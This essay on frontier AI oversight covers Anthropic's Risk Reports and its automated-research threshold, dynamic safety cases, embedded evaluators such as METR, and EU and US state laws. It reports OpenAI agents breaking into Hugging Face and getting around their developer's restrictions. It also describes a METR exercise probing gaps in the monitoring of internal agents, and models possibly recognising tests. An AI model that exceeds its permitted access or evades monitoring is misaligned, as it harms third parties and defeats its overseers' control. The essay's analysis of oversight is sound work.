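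The report must cover every model that is public on the coverage date. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic finds that the model's risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

Anthropic's experts then draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to what competitors' models already pose, the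 board and the trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic can redact the public version but must disclose each redaction.

The report must also review whether any decision made since the last report to deploy an in-scope model internally still looks reasonable. This gives decision-makers a reason to write down their grounds at the time.

A model released the day after a coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because the current report could come out 30 days later without it and the next one up to six months after that. Off-cycle analyses are meant to fill this gap. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must do so within 30 days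 of determining that the risks are greater, and it may determine this well after staff began using the model.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the public version leaves out this much. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by which time the chief executive has already approved the report.

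The trust can also request a review when the conditions do not hold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a wider assessment.

### The threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic would meet its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with AI's contribution to research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so ninefold yearly growth in effective compute would become 81-fold. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with what it would expect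 without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Until February 2026 Anthropic had a lower threshold than this one, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company clarified the replacement in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, AI that greatly speeds up research would not meet the threshold if other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

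In the August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated the factor implied by the figures in the private version as 1.97. Because this estimate is so close to two, a small change in method could put it above the threshold.

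Anthropic next discussed the threshold in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might meet the threshold imminently. It had not designated any current model as past the threshold. It had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to Yang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews.

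On 9 November Anthropic published the system card, a report on tests and safety, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since only the first is about a single model.

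It makes sense for a developer to act on a forecast here, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when it built its current models, and if it waits for them it will decide too late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, on the grounds that confidential details could speed up other developers.

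Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or delay a release, since it had dropped its implied commitment to do so in February. Under version 3.4 its plan at this point is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models;
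- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them;
- report on all of this in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

The policy gives no deadline for these measures. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. It finished its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of bug bounties held between April and September. The comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons, while the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general.

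After the decision, Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces this to a promise he made earlier in the autumn. Much of Anthropic's response to the threshold was therefore work it had already started.

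It is also unclear whether the decision triggers the stricter reporting rules. The 30-day deadline applies to a model already in internal use, and mandatory external review to a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic based its decision on its rate of progress and on future models. Read literally, the rules might let it publish its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, without the mandatory review, even though its plan for the threshold includes an outside reviewer. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating every Risk Report from now on as covering a highly capable model.

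### Keeping a safety argument current

A developer can also build the reasons for reassessment into the argument that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form, with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If new evidence undermines a claim, a reader can work out which conclusions may no longer hold.

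An ordinary safety case goes out of date. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed that engineers connect the safety case's argument to data from the working system and update it throughout the system's life. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) applied this to AI, using methods from self-driving cars. It attaches measurable indicators, each with a limit, to the claims in the argument. When an indicator passes its limit, software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as doubtful, and people then review the argument.

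Suppose a developer argues that its chatbot does not make it much easier for a novice to build a biological weapon. The argument depends on four smaller claims, shown here with invented numbers.

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier screens every conversation | Share of conversations with a classifier result | Below 99.9% | Engineer on call closes the unscreened route |
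| The classifier catches dangerous requests | Share of planted test requests it blocks each week | Below 95% | Safety team retests and retrains it |
| Jailbreaks do not last | Longest time a known universal jailbreak has gone unfixed | Over 48 hours | A named executive decides whether to restrict access |
| The last trial with novices still describes the model | Gain on a biology benchmark since that trial | Over 5 points | The developer runs a new trial |

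Suppose an engineer opens a new route for business customers and forgets to connect the classifier. The route carries 2% of conversations, so the share with a classifier result falls to 98%. The other three indicators do not change. The classifier still blocks 97% of the planted requests, because they all go through the old route. Even if staff split the planted requests between the routes in proportion to traffic, that figure would fall only to about 95%, although an attacker on the new route would face no classifier. The drop in the first indicator shows the mistake as soon as the figures arrive. The software marks the main claim as doubtful, the engineer closes the route, and the safety team searches the unscreened conversations for anything dangerous.

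The same system should treat a missing reading as a failure. Otherwise a broken monitor would leave the argument looking sound, and a gap could last for months, as Anthropic's did.

Setting the limits in advance also makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. If the limits are too tight, staff will face constant false alarms, and if they are too loose, the claim could be false long before anyone looks at it. Whoever sets a limit should record why they chose it, so that a later change is easy to question.

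This method cannot fix an argument that was wrong from the start, and Cârlan and colleagues' proposal does not cover whether the original argument was correct. Some claims also have no good indicator, such as Anthropic's claim that its models are very unlikely to have pervasive, severe misalignment that it does not know about. Anthropic could track how often its models appear to realise they are being tested, but it acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that this may happen more often than it believes. For such claims, the developer should set a date for people to re-examine the reasoning, even if every indicator is within its limit.

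## How outside evaluators check developers over time

When a developer re-examines its own safety argument, its staff may overlook a flaw or judge it too kindly. Outsiders can check their work, but until 2026 most of them saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release, and saw very little of the company that built it.

### From testing models to working inside the company

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests over the internet. This is enough to measure much of what the model can do, but it does not show which internal systems the developer's own agents can reach, how well the company monitors those agents, or whether anyone acts on an alert. A developer may not arrange any outside tests of a model it never plans to release.

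Some evaluators have gone further by reviewing a developer's documents. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, reading both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR conceded that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review. METR again received the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

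In May METR published a review of how Anthropic's February Risk Report dealt with automated research. METR had doubts about the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests of the model. From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR caught an error and a gap in the argument, but Anthropic had built the case and selected most of the evidence.

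In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. They can test a safeguard directly, ask the engineer who built it why it works that way, and compare the answer with the incident log. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote evaluators cannot easily do the same with a copy of the developer's systems. The copy goes out of date as the real systems change, and an evaluator has no good way to confirm that it was accurate to begin with. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because it does not have to send access credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weaker than its own.

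### The first cases

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking parts of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses in how much of the agents' activity the system covered and how reliably it caught harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed one of them in under 24 hours. METR thought at least one would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped.

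The pilot was small. In its account, METR does not mention any test of what happens after an alert, such as whether it reaches someone with the authority to act. METR also does not describe a procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

The second case was an investigation at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research sent a small number of people, who planned to spend two days on site. They spent six, because early drafts of their report raised questions they could answer only by going back. Their material included roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. That was too much for a small team to read, so they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.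 The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. Under these conditions, investigators can reconstruct much of what the agents did, but they have to trust that the records the company supplied include everything important.

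The first of these was a one-off trial and an incident triggered the second, so neither was continuous. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Akinai (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the team's six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive has also promised evaluators employee-like access, and METR now lists a test of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring among its projects.

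### Seven design choices

An invitation for an evaluator to "embed" with a developer could mean anything from a supervised afternoon visit to a permanent office. Charnock and colleagues list seven things the two need to settle and recommend an answer to each.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Any system or practice that affects risk | At least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
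| **Access** | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with the developer's own risk staff or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal |
| **Duration** | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| **Timing** | Ad hoc, periodic, event-triggered or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of continuous work |
| **Terms** | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
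| **Disclosure** | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every quarter |
| **Escalation** | No procedure, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government for the gravest unresolved cases |

One argument for continuous access is that developers keep changing their models, tools and monitors after a visit ends. It is also hard to decide how long a visit should last. A fixed length lets both sides plan, but they have to choose it before the evaluators understand the systems. The visit to OpenAI took three times as long as planned. A flexible length avoids this problem, but the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have seen enough.

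Evaluators can miss problems even if they visit repeatedly. If the developer decides when to invite them, it may do so when it expects good news. If visits follow a fixed schedule, it has time to make its practices look better than usual. If visits are triggered by events, the developer has to notice and report each event, and the harm may already have happened by then. Evaluators who arrive unannounced are more likely to see normal conditions, but the developer may need time to vet them and set up their access.

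Evaluators who work with a developer continuously avoid most of these difficulties. They learn the systems once, notice changes as they happen, and can check months later whether a fix still works. After an incident they can start work immediately, because they already have contracts, laptops and permissions.

Only the evaluators and the developer learn from continuous access unless the evaluators publish their findings. Charnock and colleagues want each quarterly report to explain the findings and the evidence for them, and list the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish a response with a plan, a timeline and its reasons for rejecting any recommendations. Quarterly reporting also suits the pace of the technology reasonably well, since three months is shorter than most of the estimated doubling times.

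There is little direct evidence for the continuous model. Charnock and colleagues could draw on only two pilots, one lasting three weeks and the other six days, and to their knowledge nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of the limits on what internal agents can do. The pilots show that a short visit can find faults, but not how many more a permanent team would find over many months. The recommendation of continuous assessment still seems right for internal monitoring, because engineers keep changing the system. Charnock and colleagues expect few parts of a company to change slowly enough for periodic visits to work as well.

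### METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026

In its largest investigation so far, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

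According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided data on training, computing power, the benchmark scores of internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Outsiders rarely see any of this. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

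The estimate that METR could explain publicly uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall estimate of about twice the earlier rate applies only to well-specified tasks.

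To judge the risk, METR also had to ask what was causing the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the benchmark result. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for research that requires judgement about what to try next.

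Readers can check only part of METR's assessment because the terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

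METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The evidence therefore doesn't necessarily make the case stronger.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, which is Anthropic's threshold, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

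A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold. METR disclosed in its review that the margin was much smaller, which no outsider with access only to the public report could have done.

METR's assessment still falls short of a standard that one of its staff had recently proposed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies could then learn in detail how their competitors handle the same problems, and scientists with no financial interest in faster progress could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard if they see only a verdict. Readers of the November assessment can examine the benchmark analysis, but they have to take much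 of the rest on trust.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern, since publishing a training method that doubles the pace of research could make the danger worse. But a company could give the same reason for removing almost anything about its research, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so. A second evaluator or a government body could read the full text and report whether the redactions were justified. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full text.

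### Whether companies act on the findings

An assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The most systematic evidence on whether this happens comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. The study draws 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

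Most of these findings did not call for a company to act. The study classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's preset criteria for significant risk. The study then looked for a public response to each one. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

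They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did not do much more, with some effect on policy found for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, because an announcement would be embarrassing or help attackers. It may already have known about the problem, or several evaluators may have reported it. It may also solve the problem by changing how it trains its next model, without linking the change to any particular report. The study's definition also excludes repairs that only the evaluator made public.

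Companies' responses are documented for 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If companies also dealt with half of the other 154 without disclosing it, they acted on 102, or 57%. The public record is consistent with both figures. It is also unclear whether METR's review influenced Anthropic's threshold decision. The decision came five days after the review, but the reasons Anthropic gave investors concerned its own progress and future models, and it may have been about to make the decision anyway.

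The study therefore gives strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a warning had any effect, and much weaker evidence about how often companies act. Embedded evaluators could help with the second question, since they can look at the system again and see whether the fault is still there. The published response that Charnock and colleagues want from developers would help with the first. (The two works are not fully independent of each other, as Stephen Casper is an author of both.)

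### Resident inspectors in other industries

Some industries already have permanent on-site inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

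A company can give outsiders long-term access to sensitive operations and still function, as these examples show. Banks hold secrets that competitors would pay for, and nuclear plants have to worry about sabotage. The argument for a permanent presence is stronger at frontier AI developers, because their models change much more in a year than a reactor does.

METR has less power than resident inspectors, who work for a regulator and have a legal right to enter. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A regulator may be able to order a repair, while METR can only recommend one and report publicly that it hasn't been made. The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

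Inspectors of banks and power plants can also check what they see against detailed rules, but AI evaluators have few settled rules, particularly on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing better evidence. If that is right, hiring people to go through a checklist would achieve little. Developers need evaluators who can design new tests, and there are not many such evaluators.

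### Cost, secrecy and independence

The shortage of qualified people is probably the most serious practical limit. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks to study one question at one company. If each of the twelve companies with a published safety framework hosted a six-person team like the one at Anthropic, evaluation organisations would need 72 people, who would have less time for research and pre-release tests. It would make more sense to start with the few developers whose internal agents are most capable and have the widest access. Developers would also have to provide security staff, equipment and a coordinator. Standard contracts would save some of this effort, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time.

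Developers may worry more about secrecy than money. People who work in an office overhear things, and an evaluator could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, logs of what evaluators open, checks on notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

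Evaluators can also be targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Incidents like these strengthen the case for keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. But controls that let the developer read every note and sit in on every conversation go too far, because staff may then be reluctant to raise concerns they have not taken to management.

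A developer that lets evaluators in also takes a legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. A developer might similarly have to produce an evaluator's findings in a lawsuit. While embedded assessments are voluntary, only the companies that host them take this risk.

An exit clause could reassure developers by letting them block publication of the findings, as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues recognise that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part but would also let them hide bad results. That drawback seems too serious, because readers can learn much less from a good report if they do not know how many bad ones the company has blocked. A narrow right to redact specific details, with a statement from the evaluator about whether the redactions affect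 the conclusions, protects secrets with less risk of hiding bad results.

Evaluators may also lose some of their independence, because people who share an office for months make friends and may come to see problems as their hosts do. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Charnock and colleagues also propose disclosing conflicts of interest, banning payments that depend on the result, and rotating staff. But new evaluators have to learn the systems from the beginning, so rotation gives up part of the benefit of having evaluators stay. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who do not work at the developer could review the findings instead.

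None of these measures fully solves the problem that evaluators need the developer's permission to come back. An evaluator whose best work depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, even if nobody ever asks it to change a report. A long contract that the developer cannot end over an unwelcome finding would reduce this pressure. So would having several evaluators at each company, since dismissing them all would be more likely to attract attention. But as long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, the developer can decline to renew their contracts.

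## What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

A law can give outsiders the right to inspect a developer's systems, or require the developer to reassess its models. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already do part of this, and similar laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply in January 2027. All of these laws let the developer decide, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable.

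### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening applicants for jobs or loans, or controlling a safety component in a machine. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however customers use it.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to treat risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Before sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds it has already set. Article 72 requires it to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, and the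 provider uses these data in its risk assessment. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

This is the fullest requirement for ongoing risk management in any of these laws, but it does not apply yet. The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

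The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and those have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
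- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

A single check at release would not satisfy Article 55 of the EU AI Act, because some risks from use appear only later. But the article sets no interval for reassessment, so a company that read only the Act would not know whether to repeat the check after a month or a year.

### The schedule in the Code of Practice

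The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the European Commission in 2025, is a voluntary interim measure. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before release and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it has chosen, such as a period of time, an amount of training compute or a new set of tools. It must update the Model Report if it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. If a planned change to the model would undermine that argument, the developer must update the report before making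 the change.

For a company's most capable models, the report also needs an update at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The company reviews its whole framework every year. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other serious harms.

Under the chapter, a signatory also defines tiers of risk, states which are acceptable, and must not proceed with development or release if the risk is above the acceptable tiers. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. There are exceptions, for instance if a company searches for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one.

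The EU AI Act is weakest on models used inside the company that develops them. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that. Some internal uses may still be covered, but the duties probably would not have applied to the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

### California's SB 53

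California's law explicitly covers internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer does not need an office in the state to be covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

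California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

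The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, internal use and what would prompt an update. The law leaves the choice of approach to the company. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it will use them when it thinks this is appropriate.

The company publishes a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act does not make clear which version binds the company in the meantime.

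Every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it specifies, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This clause does not require the company to make any assessments. That requirement comes from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal use and which the company must follow.

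Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

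The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could have qualified only under the fourth branch. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but OpenAI could have argued that this was not deception. If the incident qualified, the 15 days ran from about 20 July, when OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models, to 4 August. Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in on 16 July. The law is meant to ensure that the government is warned of loss of control, so it should be clear whether it covers a case like this.

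*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to verify it. The results should then inform later laws. This is reasonable while nobody knows which practices work best, but SB 53 gives the state few means of verification beyond the documents companies submit and what employees report.

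Employees may therefore matter a lot. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text closely follows California's law, with the same ten subjects and yearly review.

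The differences in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mostly make it stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, which would have meant by about 23 July in the Hugging Face case. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

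Illinois keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds an audit requirement. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the other two states do not require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and, from 1 January 2028, to have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

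The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. An auditor with that access in 2026 would have seen, as METR did, how close Anthropic's private estimate of research acceleration was to its threshold. The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

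The annual audit is a real improvement on self-reporting, but the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. A yearly check is probably frequent enough to establish whether a company has appointed a responsible officer and kept proper records. It is much too infrequent for finding gaps in the monitoring of internal agents. METR found several such gaps in a three-week exercise at Anthropic.

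Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for state regulation. A company operating nationally could write one framework for all three and would presumably follow the strictest wording on each point.

### The federal government

No federal statute requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned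 on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The federal government has therefore shown that it can stop a model, which none of the three state laws expressly lets a regulator do. But the arrangement centers on a single review before release. The government has not publicly explained how it decides, so developers cannot plan for the decision and outsiders cannot judge it.

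Federal law could also displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, although an executive order cannot normally override a state statute by itself. All three states allow companies to meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it includes independent audits.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has one of the most experienced government testing bodies, AISI, but no law that makes developers cooperate with it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps:

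- no definition of the harms and acceptable risks;
- no statutory power to obtain access to models;
- no independent verification of safety claims;
- no controls on training and internal deployment, or enforceable containment;
- no required safety evidence before release;
- no mandatory incident reporting;
- no power to stop a model;
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights;
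- gaps in liability and redress;
- gaps in protection for whistleblowers.

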